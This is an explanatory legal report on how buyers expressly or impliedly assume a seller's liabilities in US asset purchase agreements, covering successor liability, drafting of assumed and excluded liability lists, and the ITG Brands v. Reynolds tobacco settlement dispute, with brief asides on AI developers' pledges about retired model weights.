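# Express and Implied Assumption of Liabilities in Asset Purchase Agreements

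## What an asset sale transfers and what it leaves behind

An asset purchase agreement is a contract in which a buyer acquires listed assets of a business, such as its equipment, patents, brand and customer contracts, without acquiring the company that owns them. The selling company still exists after the closing, when the assets change hands, and it normally still owes what it owed before. The buyer takes over a liability (any debt or duty, whether due now, due later or only possible) if it agrees to do so. The assumption is express when the buyer states that agreement, and implied when a court infers it from the buyer's words or conduct. In the United States, the subject falls mainly under state law, and judges rather than legislatures have made most of the rules.

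### Shares, merger or assets

A company can acquire another company's business by buying its shares, merging with it, or buying its assets. According to *Successor Liability* (Matheson, 2011), the main legal difference is which company owes the debts afterward.

In a share purchase, the company keeps its assets and debts, and only its owner changes. If the company cannot pay its debts, the buyer loses what it paid for the shares, but creditors ordinarily cannot reach the buyer's other property because the company remains a separate legal person. In a merger, the two companies become one, and the survivor owes everything that either of them owed, including debts unknown at the time. To avoid owing the target's debts themselves, buyers often merge the target into a newly formed subsidiary, which then owes them instead. In an asset purchase, the companies remain separate, and the buyer chooses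 which assets to buy and which liabilities, if any, to take on, at a price that reflects those choices.

Matheson illustrates the point with a used car. The owner has a car worth about $10,000 and still owes a bank $9,000 on the unsecured loan that paid for it. Someone buys the car for $9,500. If the seller then fails to repay the bank, the bank cannot collect from the buyer, and neither can a pedestrian whom the seller injured the week before. A buyer who expected to take on the loan would have offered about $500. If the bank had instead held a lien on the car, meaning a right to take it if the loan went unpaid, the buyer could have lost the car without owing the bank anything.

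### The rule of non-liability and *Fogg v. Blair*

Under the general rule, a buyer does not become liable for a seller's debts merely by buying its assets. Lawyers usually trace this rule to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Fogg v. Blair* (1890).

Josiah Fogg worked for a Missouri railroad company and lent it money, and in 1870 the company agreed that it owed him $9,547.75. In 1873 it sold its entire line to a new company, which had mostly the same people and officers and which agreed, as part of the price, to take on various debts of the old one. The new company later mortgaged the railroad to secure $1,680,000 of bonds, then failed to pay the interest. By the time the bondholders' trustee sued to foreclose in 1884, Fogg had a judgment against the old company. A few months later he won a decree that both companies owed him the money, by then $18,365.11. In the foreclosure case, he sought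 to be paid ahead of the bondholders. He argued that a company's property is a trust fund for its creditors, so the new company had received the railroad subject to his claim.

The Court rejected this. Justice Field wrote that the trust-fund doctrine means only that a company must pay its debts before it distributes property to its shareholders. He wrote that a doctrine keeping property answerable for those debts after the company sells or mortgages it, in good faith and for value, "has no existence."

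The page matters when citing *Fogg*. Matheson opens with a line from the opinion, that the doctrine is "so familiar that it is surprising" anyone could suppose another, and presents it as a comment on buying assets without liabilities. The law firm Reed Smith cites the same page for the same rule. In the opinion, though, that line is about the lien rule that a judgment ranks behind a mortgage that was on the property first. The passage on selling property free of the seller's debts comes three pages later, and Matheson quotes it further on. The Court treated Fogg's claim as one that the buyer, a new company, had agreed to assume, and a lower court had already ordered the company to pay it, so the case did not decide what happens to a buyer who never agreed to assume any debts. It is still good authority that debts do not automatically transfer with property.

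The rule exists partly for fairness, since a person should not owe on a contract that someone else made or pay for an injury that someone else caused. It also has a commercial purpose, because a business is easier to sell and to price when the buyer knows which debts come with it. The rule need not hurt creditors, since a sale at a fair price changes the form of the seller's wealth but leaves the amount roughly the same. In the car example, the owner no longer has a car after the sale but does have $9,500, which is enough to repay the bank.

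That reasoning fails once the seller no longer holds the sale proceeds. According to *Successor Liability in Asset Acquisition Transactions* (Hirschoff, Lawrence and Peters, 2019), a memorandum for an American Bar Association committee, a company that sells substantially all its business often dissolves soon afterwards and distributes the proceeds to its owners, less whatever it has set aside for possible claims. Agreements occasionally forbid this until the seller has paid or provided for its debts. Creditors of a dissolved company can generally pursue its former owners, but each owner is liable only up to the amount they received, and a newspaper notice of the dissolution may shorten the time for claims.

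The same difficulty arises with a shell seller, a company that still exists but has sold its business and keeps few or no assets. A creditor can sue a shell seller, win, and collect nothing, so the obvious party to sue is the buyer, which now has the business and the customers. One such dispute reached the Wisconsin Court of Appeals after a brewery's owner sold its assets for cash and gave up its corporate status, leaving a supplier unpaid. The supplier sued the brewery's new owner, and the trial court held that the general rule protected the new owner.

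### Four exceptions, and why one of them is different

Successor liability is the body of rules under which a court can nevertheless hold a buyer of assets to the seller's debts. Most states recognise four grounds:

- **Express or implied assumption.** The buyer agreed, in the contract or through its words or conduct, to take the liability on.
- **De facto merger.** The parties called the deal a sale of assets, but it had the results of a merger, typically because the seller's owners became owners of the buyer and the seller then dissolved.
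- **Mere continuation.** The buyer is in substance the seller under a new name.
- **Fraudulent transfer.** The parties made the deal in order to put the assets out of creditors' reach.

The last of these is older than *Fogg*. In *Blair v. St. Louis, H. & K. R. Co.*, an 1884 case about the same railroad, the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that a transfer which defrauds creditors through a mere change of name is not valid against them, and that a buyer who knows of the fraud takes the property subject to its burdens. Knowledge of a debt is treated differently from knowledge of fraud. In *Fogg*, which the Supreme Court did not treat as a fraud case, the Court remarked that the bondholders' rights would have been the same even if they had known about Fogg's claim.

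How much the exceptions matter depends heavily on the state, as West describes in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability in U.S. Distressed Asset Purchase*. Texas has abolished de facto merger and mere continuation by statute, and a bankruptcy court there concluded in 2014 that only express assumption remains. Delaware keeps mere continuation but confines it to a buyer that is really the same legal entity as the seller, as shown by shared officers, directors or shareholders. New York is much looser. In *Avamer 57 Fee LLC v. Hunter Boot USA LLC* (2025), two buyers had acquired the American assets of the maker of Hunter boots but had not assumed its Manhattan office lease. The seller told its landlord that it was about to dissolve and had no money for rent, and the landlord sued the buyers. The trial court dismissed the claim, but an appellate court revived it on the theory of mere continuation,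 citing factors such as the transfer of substantially all the assets and the continuation of the same business under the same name. West objects that nearly every sale of a whole business has those features, which seems right. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, so the buyers may still win.

Some states go further for defective products, and separate statutes cover matters such as unpaid taxes and environmental cleanup. Litigation has also grown. Hirschoff and colleagues searched for decisions mentioning both de facto merger and successor liability and found 266 in the five years to June 1998 and 755 in the five years to June 2018. The search counted mentions, so it is weak evidence of how often buyers lose.

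As Matheson writes, assumption "really is not an exception at all" to the rule that an asset buyer does not take on the seller's liabilities, because a buyer who contracts to take a liability has chosen it and has presumably paid less for the assets. De facto merger, mere continuation and fraudulent transfer do not require the buyer's agreement, and they can apply even to a buyer who refused the liability in writing.

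An agreement may say that the buyer takes none of the seller's liabilities except those on a list. Hirschoff and colleagues consider such a disclaimer useless against a claim of de facto merger or mere continuation, since the creditor never signed it. The disclaimer is central to a claim of assumption, however, because that dispute is about what the buyer agreed to. Matheson cites *Source One Enterprises v. CDC Acquisition*, a 2004 decision by a federal court in Minnesota, in which a precisely worded refusal defeated the claim that the buyer had assumed a contract liability. A buyer can still undo a careful clause by how it behaves afterwards, but a drafter has far more control over assumption than over the other three grounds, which depend largely on who owns the buyer, what becomes of the seller and whether the buyer paid a fair price. The rest of this report deals with assumption, and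 with the other grounds only where a creditor also relies on them.

### Who bears the debt, and whom the creditor can sue

The buyer and seller in an asset sale can agree on which of them will bear a liability. Whether the creditor can sue the buyer, the seller or both is a separate question, since the creditor is usually not a party to the agreement.

When a company that owes a supplier $100,000 sells its business, the agreement may list the debt among the assumed liabilities, which the buyer promises to pay. As between the two companies, the buyer must then pay. But the supplier has not released the seller, so it can still demand payment from the seller. If the seller pays, it can recover the amount from the buyer. The seller is free of the debt only if the supplier agrees to accept the buyer in its place, an arrangement called a novation.

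Suppose the agreement leaves the debt with the seller as an excluded liability, but a court finds that the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller. The supplier can then collect $100,000 from the buyer, and the buyer can seek reimbursement from the seller, usually under an indemnity, a promise in the agreement to cover such a loss. The court has not overridden the bargain, since the seller still ought to bear the cost. If the seller is a shell, though, the indemnity is worth little and the buyer ends up bearing a debt it expressly declined. Buyers therefore often hold back part of the price in escrow or reserve a right to deduct from later instalments. Hirschoff and colleagues warn that both protections tend to run out before slow claims arrive, such as those over pollution or defective products.

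The U.S. Supreme Court treated the two questions separately in *Keller v. Ashford*, decided in the same term as *Fogg*. Ashford had received a deed to four lots in the District of Columbia, with a clause in which he assumed payment of the mortgages on them. He apparently did not know of the deed when the owner, Thompson, signed it, but he took possession, collected rents and later sold two of the lots. The Court held that he could not keep these benefits while refusing the mortgage debt the deed imposed. Keller held an unpaid $2,000 note secured by a mortgage on one of the lots. A sale under an earlier mortgage had left nothing for her, and she could not collect the judgment she had won against Thompson.

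The Court held that Keller could not sue Ashford at law on his promise to pay the debt, because he had made it to Thompson and for Thompson's benefit. As between the two men, however, Ashford had become the main debtor and Thompson something like his guarantor. A court of equity would therefore let Keller enforce Thompson's right against Ashford. She got her decree, but she could claim no more from Ashford than Thompson could. Creditors now have other ways to recover from a buyer who has assumed a debt, and these vary by state.

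Fogg lost to the bondholders even though the new railroad company had agreed to take on his debt and a court had ordered it to pay him. A creditor's right to sue the buyer is not a claim on the assets the buyer acquired, and the bondholders had a mortgage on those assets.

This matters to AI developers because much of what they own can be sold as assets, including model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which can be copied as a file) and compute (the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run models). A developer could sell either and remain as a shell company. Some developers have begun to make promises to their models, such as keeping a model's weights after its retirement. Buying the weights would not by itself bind the buyer to such a promise.

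## Writing the lists of assumed and excluded liabilities

Whether a buyer has expressly assumed a liability depends mainly on the lists of assumed and excluded liabilities near the front of the asset purchase agreement. Drafters have to allow for claims that nobody will make for years. Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps sells one to a food plant in March, then sells its whole pump business on June 30. In October the pump fails because of a casting flaw that nobody knew about on June 30, and it floods the plant. The plant's owner claims $1.2 million. The wording of the lists decides whether the buyer or the seller of the business bears the loss.

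Many of the clauses below come from Everstream's *Notice of Filing of Asset Purchase Agreement with Successful Bidder* (2025). Everstream, a fiber-optic network operator in Cleveland, filed for bankruptcy in May 2025 and agreed that July to sell much of its business to Bluebird MidWest. A bankruptcy sale needs court approval, and the court's order can protect the buyer in ways an ordinary contract cannot, but the lists follow the usual pattern.

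### Defining "liability"

Both lists rely on the defined term "liabilities", so a duty outside the definition is on neither list. The definition in the Everstream agreement begins with "any liability, Debt, guarantee, claim, demand, expense, commitment or obligation" and also includes contingent liabilities and those not yet due. Action Face's *Notice of Sale of Estate Property* (2024) contains a form agreement for selling a bankrupt company's software and trademarks. Its definition covers liabilities "known or unknown, asserted or unasserted", words that the Everstream definition lacks, but omits "commitment". The Everstream definition's lack of "unknown" probably does no harm, since it ends with "of every kind and description", but adding the word has no drawback.

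Whether a wide definition of "liabilities" favours the buyer or the seller depends on the form of the lists. It protects a buyer who takes a few listed items and leaves everything else with the seller, but it increases what the buyer owes if the buyer takes all liabilities connected with the business. Anyone who changes the form of the lists late in a negotiation should therefore reread the definition.

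The word "contingent" needs particular care. A contingent liability depends on an event that may never happen. For example, a company that has guaranteed someone else's loan must pay only if the borrower defaults. It is less clear whether the pump had created a contingent liability by June 30, because the seller had delivered a flawed product but no flood had happened and nobody could yet have sued over one. Justice Freedman (2008), in *American Std., Inc. v Oakfabco, Inc*, cites a 1984 ruling by New York's highest court that a buyer who had assumed liabilities existing at the closing had not assumed contingent tort liabilities, meaning possible claims for wrongs such as negligence. A drafter who wants to settle who bears the pump claim should therefore name it, for example as "claims for injury or damage caused by products sold before the closing, whenever the injury or damage occurs".

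Including the word "commitment" in the definition of liabilities matters for duties that involve no payment. A company may have announced that it will support a product for ten years without promising this to anyone in a contract. A court might hesitate to call the announcement an obligation but could more easily call it a commitment. An AI developer's public pledge to keep the weights of a retired model is similar. If the definition includes commitments and the buyer takes only listed liabilities, an unlisted pledge stays with the seller. But a seller that has transferred the weights and kept no copy cannot fulfill it. A party that cares about such a duty should name it in the list of assumed liabilities and state what the buyer must do.

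### Choosing the form of the assumed list

In the narrowest form, the buyer assumes only the liabilities listed on a schedule. *Asset Sales Under Texas Law* (Long, 2023) offers as an example of good practice a 2022 agreement in which the buyer assumes the listed items "and no other Liabilities". The buyer can then price every item, and the seller has to pay everything else out of the sale proceeds, including any debt that the parties forgot. A short schedule can also hurt the buyer, because unpaid suppliers may stop delivering to the business it has just bought. This is one reason buyers agree to assume some debts. According to Hirschoff and colleagues, buyers typically take on unpaid supplier bills and the future performance of contracts and leases, and refuse liabilities for products already sold, earlier taxes, pollution and employee benefit plans.

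A schedule of assumed liabilities can still leave a claim in dispute. When Capewell bought the timer and switch line of M.H. Rhodes in 2000, the schedule included warranty obligations but not negligence claims, according to a decision published by the New York State Courts in a lawsuit over a fire. A customer whose product fails can often bring both kinds of claim over the same event. A buyer that assumes warranty obligations should state whether it will only repair and replace products or also pay for the damage they cause.

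A middle form uses the seller's accounts to define the assumed liabilities. *Reflections on Successor Liability* describes a customary arrangement in which the buyer takes the liabilities on the seller's books at a set date, those added since in the ordinary course of business, and any others that the parties list. Dresser, for instance, bought a maker of pneumatic tools and assumed the liabilities "reflected on the Balance Sheet as of March 23, 1969", together with recorded liabilities from then until the closing. In *Bippus v. Norton Co* (1977), before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the parties still disputed whether Dresser had assumed injury claims over tools made before the sale.

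Defining the assumed liabilities by reference to the accounts works well for debts of a known amount but less well for estimates. Suppose the pump maker's balance sheet includes a $200,000 reserve for product claims. The seller can argue that the buyer assumed product claims in general, since they appear on the balance sheet, and the buyer can argue that it assumed only $200,000 of them. Adding "up to the amount reserved" would settle the point in the buyer's favour.

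In the broadest form, the buyer assumes all liabilities connected with the business or its assets. This suits a seller that wants to leave the industry or dissolve. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Pro-Seller Taxable Purchase of Assets*, assumed liabilities generally count for tax purposes as part of what the buyer paid. A buyer that pays $9 million and assumes $1 million of debt has a cost of $10 million, plus its expenses.

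Courts have often read broad assumption clauses literally. In *Kessinger v. Grefco* (1989), according to Long, a federal appeals court held that a buyer who assumed all the seller's liabilities had also assumed those for the seller's own negligence and for defective products, though the clause mentioned neither. But in *Southland v. Ashland Oil* (1988), a federal court in New Jersey refused to treat general wording as shifting cleanup costs under the main federal pollution statute. Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the wording is specific and conspicuous. Long argues that an assumption of the same risk should meet the same test, but Texas courts have not decided this. A seller relying on a broad clause can avoid the question by naming negligence, defective products and the pollution statutes in conspicuous type.

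### Drawing the line in time

A buyer that takes over a working business usually accepts the liabilities that come from running it after the closing and refuses the earlier ones. This division is hard to apply when one claim involves several dates. For example, a flawed pump may be made and sold before the closing, then fail and lead to a customer's demand after it.

"Arising after the closing" is the least precise way to separate assumed from excluded liabilities, because a liability may arise either when someone can first sue or when the seller does the thing that later causes the harm. The pump liability arose in October on the first reading and no later than March on the second.

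"Accruing" has two technical meanings. For lawyers, a claim usually accrues when the claimant can first sue, which in some states can be when the claimant discovers the harm. For accountants, a cost accrues as a company uses what it is paying for, as wages do from day to day. The word therefore works well for wages and rent. The Everstream agreement also uses it to divide pollution liabilities. Bluebird takes those "accruing after the Closing" and the sellers keep those accruing before it. If fuel had leaked from a tank in 2020 and a regulator ordered a cleanup in 2026, each side could argue that the other should pay.

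"Relating to a period" assigns a cost to the days it covers, regardless of when the bill arrives. This is the best wording for taxes. The Everstream agreement splits property taxes by day for a year that includes the closing, and the sellers bear the share for the days up to and including the closing date. If a closing fell on May 26, the 146th day of the year, the sellers would bear 146/365 of a $100,000 bill, or $40,000. The wording does not suit product claims, because a flawed pump does not belong to any particular period.

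Some agreements avoid all three expressions and use a single event to decide who bears a liability. In a clause in Law Insider's *assumption of certain liabilities and obligations*, the buyer assumes product claims over goods that it sells itself. Under that rule, an invoice can settle most disputes, and the pump claim would stay with the seller. But the buyer would be liable for flaws in any finished pumps that were in stock at the closing and that it later sold. When Houdaille sold the shares of several subsidiaries in 1986, it kept liability claims "on a claims made basis through the date of the Closing", according to a decision published by the New York State Courts. Under a similar clause, the pump claim would go to the buyer, because the plant's owner made it after the closing.

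The most elaborate wording in the Everstream agreement covers liabilities under the contracts that Bluebird took over. Bluebird assumed them only to the extent that they came from periods on or after the closing, and from facts "first arising after the Closing". It did not assume them if they came from an earlier condition that would, "with or without notice or lapse of time", result in a breach by the sellers. That exclusion covers faults that have not yet become breaches at the closing. If a contract allows 30 days to fix a fault and the closing falls on day 20, the sellers keep the liability.

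A seller may object that it could then have to pay for harm the buyer made worse. The phrase "to the extent" helps because it lets a court divide a liability. Suppose the buyer's technician serviced the pump in August and missed a visible crack, and a court found the buyer responsible for a quarter of the damage. The buyer would bear $300,000 and the seller $900,000. Without the phrase, each side would argue that the other owed the full amount.

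A loose time limit can leave it unclear which liabilities the buyer has assumed, as happened when American Standard sold a boiler business in 1970 to a company later called OakFabco. The buyer assumed all liabilities "existing and outstanding at the Closing Date", and the agreement's examples included claims over any product that the business had sold or installed by that date. The boilers had asbestos insulation. Roger Creech had worked on one at his school in 1962, and he learned in 2002 that he had cancer. Judge Becker (2006), writing for a Washington appeals court in *Creech v. Agco Corp*, held that the buyer had not assumed his claim because it did not exist in 1970. That court read "existing and outstanding" as limiting all the examples that followed.

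New York's highest court read the same contract the other way. Judge Smith (2010), in *American Std., Inc. v OakFabco, Inc*, relied on the deal's stated purpose of transferring the whole business subject to all its debts. The contract's examples included warranty and repair obligations, and the court thought it absurd that the buyer could turn away a customer whose boiler failed after the closing. The court thus interpreted the general rule in light of an example, while the Washington court had limited the example to fit the rule. A drafter can prevent such conflicting readings by checking that no example is broader than the definition it illustrates, or by adding "whether or not the claim exists at the closing".

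### The excluded list and the words that rank the lists

If the buyer assumes only listed items, an excluded list is not strictly necessary. Drafters include one because it removes arguments about borderline items and because the seller's indemnity usually refers to it. The Everstream agreement has a catch-all that excludes all liabilities of the sellers or the business "that are not Assumed Liabilities". Nineteen numbered examples follow, including debt, unpaid bills from before the closing, and investigations by public authorities into earlier periods.

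A catch-all can also favour the seller. In *Philadelphia Electric Co. v. Hercules* (1985), as Long describes it, the buyer had assumed all the seller's debts, obligations and liabilities except one warranty claim. A federal appeals court held that the buyer had assumed everything else.

If neither the list of assumed liabilities nor the list of excluded liabilities has a catch-all, a claim that nobody foresaw is on neither list. The general rule leaves such a claim with the seller, but the seller can argue that the excluded list names everything it agreed to keep. If both lists have a catch-all, the claim is on both.

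When two clauses overlap, one that is "subject to" the other gives way to it, and one that applies "notwithstanding" the other overrides it. The Everstream drafters used both expressions. The assumed list is subject to the exclusions, and the excluded list applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Agreement", so the sellers keep any liability that is on both lists. If both lists began with "notwithstanding any other provision", the agreement would not establish which one prevails.

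If the exclusions prevail over the assumptions, each exclusion needs an exception for any liability it covers that the buyer agreed to assume. Bluebird assumed all liabilities under the finance leases it took over, except the cost of curing past defaults, while the sellers kept all debt. Accountants often count a finance lease as debt because it works much like a loan, so the exclusion for debt might have cancelled the assumption. The drafters prevented this by excepting finance leases from the exclusion. A lawyer who adds an exclusion late in a negotiation can easily miss such a conflict, and the parties may not notice it until a lessor asks for payment.

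### Contracts and missing consents

A contract is both an asset and a source of liabilities, so the agreement has to address it in two lists. The asset list identifies the contracts the buyer gets, and the list of assumed liabilities states which duties under them the buyer takes on. The Action Face form has the buyer "purchase, assume, and accept" a group of assets that includes certain contracts. A drafter who borrows that wording should state separately whether the buyer takes responsibility for the seller's past breaches, because a bare promise to assume a contract could be read to include them.

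Buyers want to choose contracts late, after studying them, while sellers want to know early what they will be left with. Under the Everstream agreement, Bluebird could choose from a list of the sellers' contracts until the deadline for bids. After that, the parties could remove a chosen contract only by agreement, though Bluebird had fourteen days to choose any contract discovered later. The list included an estimate of each contract's cure cost, the amount needed to remedy existing defaults. Bankruptcy law generally requires a seller to deal with those defaults before transferring a contract, and here the sellers agreed to pay. Outside bankruptcy, the parties have to agree who is responsible for existing defaults.

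Many contracts also forbid a party to transfer them without the other party's consent. The Everstream agreement is therefore not an agreement to transfer any contract if the transfer would be a breach and the bankruptcy court cannot override the restriction. The sellers keep such a contract at the closing and continue to seek consent, while the two sides try to agree on an arrangement, such as a subcontract, that gives Bluebird the benefit of the contract and the burden of performing it. Until they agree on one, the sellers enforce the contract for Bluebird and pass on the money they receive, less expenses. All this ends no later than six months after the closing.

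Under the agreement, a contract held back for lack of consent becomes an "Excluded Contract", and Bluebird bears its burdens only if they are assumed liabilities. But the relevant item on the assumed list covers transferred contracts. Another provision removes held-back contracts from the transferred group only when the interim period ends, so Bluebird probably bears their burdens until then. It would be simpler to state that the buyer pays for performing a held-back contract from the closing until the interim arrangement ends.

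If the parties omit such a provision and a customer refuses consent after the closing, the seller still owes the customer the work but no longer has the staff or equipment to do it. Those are now with the buyer, which has no contract with the customer.

### Indemnities, the closing papers and outsiders

A well-drafted agreement backs both lists with indemnities, because a creditor may sue either company regardless of which list a liability is on. The buyer indemnifies the seller for assumed liabilities, and the seller indemnifies the buyer for excluded ones.

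The indemnities should use the same defined terms as the lists and should not share the limits that apply to other promises. Sellers also indemnify buyers for inaccurate statements about the business, usually up to a cap and for a limited time. According to Hirschoff and colleagues, the indemnity for excluded liabilities usually has no cap and no minimum claim. If a drafter puts both indemnities in one clause with one expiry date, the buyer loses protection against excluded liabilities when that date passes. Sellers benefit from such a date, and Merck argued for one unsuccessfully over talc claims seven years after a sale to Bayer, according to Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Contract Claims Against Buyer*.

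The party that bears a liability should also have access to the insurance that covers it. Everstream and its affiliates kept their insurance policies and the right to recover under them, which makes sense for sellers that keep past claims. A buyer that assumes claims over products already sold needs access to the policies that cover them. *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements*, a bulletin from the law firm Taft, suggests that buyers ask to become additional insureds on policies that cover earlier occurrences, or have the seller buy "tail" cover for earlier occurrences that come to light later. These measures may not help with the pump, because the flood happened after the closing even though the flaw dates from before it. The seller may also have had no reason to buy new insurance by the time of the flood. The parties should ask the insurer specifically about products that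 fail after the closing.

At the closing the buyer usually signs a short document, often combined with the bill of sale, in which it assumes the liabilities. Restating the list there is a mistake. The boiler buyer signed an undertaking that repeated the assumption in slightly different words. The Washington court based its reading on that undertaking, while the New York court worked from the main agreement. A clause in Law Insider's *assumed liabilities of purchaser* avoids the problem by having the buyer assume "all of the Assumed Liabilities" in accordance with the main agreement.

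The last matching clause limits outsiders' rights. The Everstream agreement gives rights only to the parties and some named groups, such as the lenders financing Bluebird's purchase. Any other outsider meant to have a right needs a similar exception. A narrower clause in the same Law Insider collection provides that the assumption does not give outsiders greater rights against the buyer than they would have had against the seller. Bluebird also acquired the sellers' defenses to the liabilities it assumed, so it could contest a doubtful bill as the sellers could have. How far such clauses stop a creditor from suing depends on state law.

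### The $1.2 million claim under three clauses

Suppose that the $1.2 million includes $40,000 for a new pump, and that no other clause in the agreement deals with products sold before the closing.

| The buyer assumes | Who bears the claim | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Only the items on a schedule: supplier bills, and repair or replacement under warranty | The seller, except for the $40,000 | Very little |
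| All liabilities of the business arising after the closing | Probably the buyer | When the liability arose |
| All liabilities relating to the assets | Probably the buyer | Whether a pump sold in March relates to assets sold in June |

Under the schedule, the buyer replaces the pump and the seller bears the remaining $1,160,000. If the schedule referred only to "warranty obligations", the plant's owner could describe the flood damage as a breach of warranty, and the seller would argue that the buyer had assumed liability for all of it.

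The "arising after the closing" clause is the most likely to end in a lawsuit. The boiler buyer in Washington had assumed liabilities existing at the closing, and it avoided liability because the claim did not exist then. The same reasoning works against the pump buyer, which has assumed liabilities that arise later. If a claim exists only once someone has suffered harm, the flood claim arose after the closing. The buyer can answer that the liability arose when the seller delivered a flawed pump. The Everstream wording would support that answer, because the flaw was a condition that existed before the closing and would in time result in a breach by the seller.

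Under the clause about assets, the buyer can argue that the pump was not among the assets it bought, since the food plant already owned it. The seller can point to the designs, molds and brand that the buyer did acquire. In *Ramos v. Collins & Aikman Group* (1997), which Long discusses, the parties also disagreed about which assets were acquired. A federal court in Massachusetts treated the list of assets as incomplete and held that the buyer had assumed possible future product claims, since the agreement did not exclude them. The pump seller would probably win for similar reasons. If the clause covered liabilities relating to "the business", the buyer could not make its argument.

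Even the schedule protects the buyer only as far as the seller can pay. If a court held the buyer liable to the plant's owner as a mere continuation of the seller, and the seller had only the $500,000 in escrow left, the buyer would bear the other $700,000.

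## How courts read the lists when buyer and seller disagree

A court deciding which company bears a liability reads the asset purchase agreement much as it would any other contract. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American deals, the judge asks what the words would mean to a reasonable outsider. If only one meaning is reasonable, the judge applies it without looking at drafts, emails or testimony about what the negotiators wanted. If two are reasonable, the contract is ambiguous, and the companies may have to go to trial over that evidence.

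### The Florida settlement and the sale of four brands

In August 1997 R.J. Reynolds and other cigarette makers settled Florida's lawsuit over the cost of treating smokers. The state dropped its claims, and the companies promised to pay it every year in perpetuity. Vice Chancellor Will (2025), in *ITG Brands, LLC v. Reynolds American, Inc*, mistakenly dates the settlement to 1995.

Each year's payment starts from a base sum that rises with inflation. The sum falls if the companies together sell fewer cigarettes than in 1997. If their combined profits have nevertheless risen since 1997, they also owe a profit adjustment. The companies divide the base sum and the volume reduction according to market share, so a company that sells more cigarettes pays more. They divide the profit adjustment according to how much each company's profits have grown since 1996.

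On July 15, 2014, Reynolds agreed to sell the Winston, Salem, Kool and Maverick brands to ITG Brands, a subsidiary of Imperial Tobacco, in a deal worth about $7.1 billion that closed on June 12, 2015. Both sides knew about the Florida settlement, and the agreement required ITG to use "reasonable best efforts" to join it, so ITG had to try but was not obliged to succeed. ITG joined a similar settlement in Mississippi but never joined Florida's, and after the closing neither company paid Florida anything for the four brands.

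ITG argued that its duty to try had ended at the closing. Chancellor Bouchard rejected this argument in 2017 because accepting it would have rewarded ITG for stalling until it owned the brands. By then Florida and Philip Morris, which had also signed the settlement, had sued ITG and Reynolds in a Florida court. In August 2018 that court ordered Reynolds alone to make the settlement payments on the four brands' sales since the closing, "unless and until ITG becomes a Settling Defendant."

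ITG avoided liability in Florida because the state's right to payment came from the settlement, which Reynolds had signed and ITG had not. Florida had never agreed to accept ITG in Reynolds's place. The asset purchase agreement determined which company should ultimately bear the cost, and ITG had already asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to interpret it in February 2017. The Delaware court later ruled for Reynolds, which did not contradict the Florida ruling because Reynolds still owes Florida and can recover the cost from ITG.

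### Why ITG had to reimburse Reynolds

In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *ITG Brands, LLC v. Reynolds American, Inc.*, the companies fought mainly over one item on the list of assumed liabilities. ITG had taken on all liabilities "arising, directly or indirectly, out of" the use of the acquired assets from the closing onward, other than excluded liabilities. In 2019, Chancellor Bouchard found both companies' readings reasonable. Vice Chancellor Will took over the case in 2021 and ruled in September 2022 that the wording was unambiguous and that ITG had assumed the liability.

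Will divided the clause into three requirements. First, the liability had to arise, directly or indirectly, out of the use of the acquired assets. ITG used the brands by selling cigarettes under them, and the Florida judgment charged Reynolds for those sales, so ITG's use was the "basis for (and measure of)" the liability. Second, the use had to occur from the closing onward. This requirement was easily met because the judgment covered the period after June 12, 2015. Third, the liability could not be an excluded one. The words "other than Excluded Liabilities" gave the excluded list priority over the clause, as "subject to" would have done, so a single matching exclusion would have protected ITG, but Will found none.

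ITG's best argument was that the duty to pay came from the old settlement and not from brands such as Winston. Without Reynolds's 1997 promise, neither company would have owed Florida anything under the settlement for ITG's sales. The Florida court had also found that ITG "has no obligations" under the settlement.

Those points are true, but they show only that the settlement was one cause of the liability. The clause did not require the use of the assets to be the sole cause or even the main one, and the word "indirectly" allowed for other causes. Each year's payment depended on both the old settlement promise and new sales. If ITG had stopped selling the brands, those brands would have stopped adding to Reynolds's share.

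If Reynolds had instead agreed in 1997 to pay Florida $20 million a year regardless of anyone's sales, that debt would have stayed with Reynolds, because ITG's use of the brands would neither have created it nor changed its size. Under such a clause, the age of a promise therefore matters less than whether the buyer's own activity determines what is due.

ITG Brands also relied on the other items in the list, one of which dealt expressly with some costs of the state settlements, including certain lawyers' fees that rose with sales after the closing. On appeal, it argued that Will's reading of "use of the Transferred Assets" covered anything connected with its business after the closing and made the other items redundant. It added that Reynolds had once argued for the opposite reading of the item on settlements.

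The objection has some force, because courts try to give every clause a purpose and these parties had plainly thought about the settlements separately. Courts also tend to prefer a specific provision to a general one, but only if the two conflict. Two items that each put liabilities on the buyer can overlap without conflicting, and cautious drafters often list the same debt twice. ITG needed words making the settlement item the only one that applied to settlements. On Reynolds's change of position, Will had already ruled that going along with another party's interpretation does not amount to accepting its conduct and does not forfeit a claim.

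ITG next relied on the excluded list. Reynolds had kept certain liabilities connected with any "smoking and health-related" legal action, and Florida had originally sued over the health costs of smoking. In an October 2023 opinion, Will held that ITG had raised this argument too late and was wrong anyway. The agreement used the phrase where it divided claims by period, and there it meant illnesses that resulted from smoking before the closing and led to lawsuits afterwards. Will also rejected ITG's complaint that Reynolds had hindered its attempts to join the settlement, because ITG had promised to pay the assumed liabilities from the closing and the conduct it complained of happened later.

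### What Reynolds recovered

Reynolds paid Florida $144.1 million in October 2020 for the years 2015 to 2019, including $19.7 million of interest, and about $27 million a year after that. By the end of 2023, Reynolds had paid $251,494,528.02 for brands it no longer owned. On March 3, 2025, Will ordered ITG to reimburse the full amount, with further interest compounded quarterly.

ITG wanted a deduction from the award because its failure to join the settlement had saved Reynolds money. The Florida judgment treated the four brands as though Reynolds still owned them, so their 1996 profits counted in Reynolds's starting figure. This reduced Reynolds's measured profit growth since 1996, and therefore its share of the profit adjustment. In 2018 Reynolds bore 90% of the profit component in Mississippi, where ITG had joined, and none of it in Florida. Reynolds accepted that it had saved $112.8 million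 from 2015 to 2023. Deducting that would have reduced the award to about $138.7 million.

Will refused to deduct the savings because they did not come from the breach. The agreement did not require ITG to succeed in joining the settlement, and the court had not found that ITG failed to try. ITG breached the agreement by refusing to bear a liability it had assumed. If ITG had stayed out of the settlement but reimbursed Reynolds every year, Reynolds would have had the same savings and no loss. A deduction would also have given ITG the financial benefit of joining without the obligations, leaving it little reason to join.

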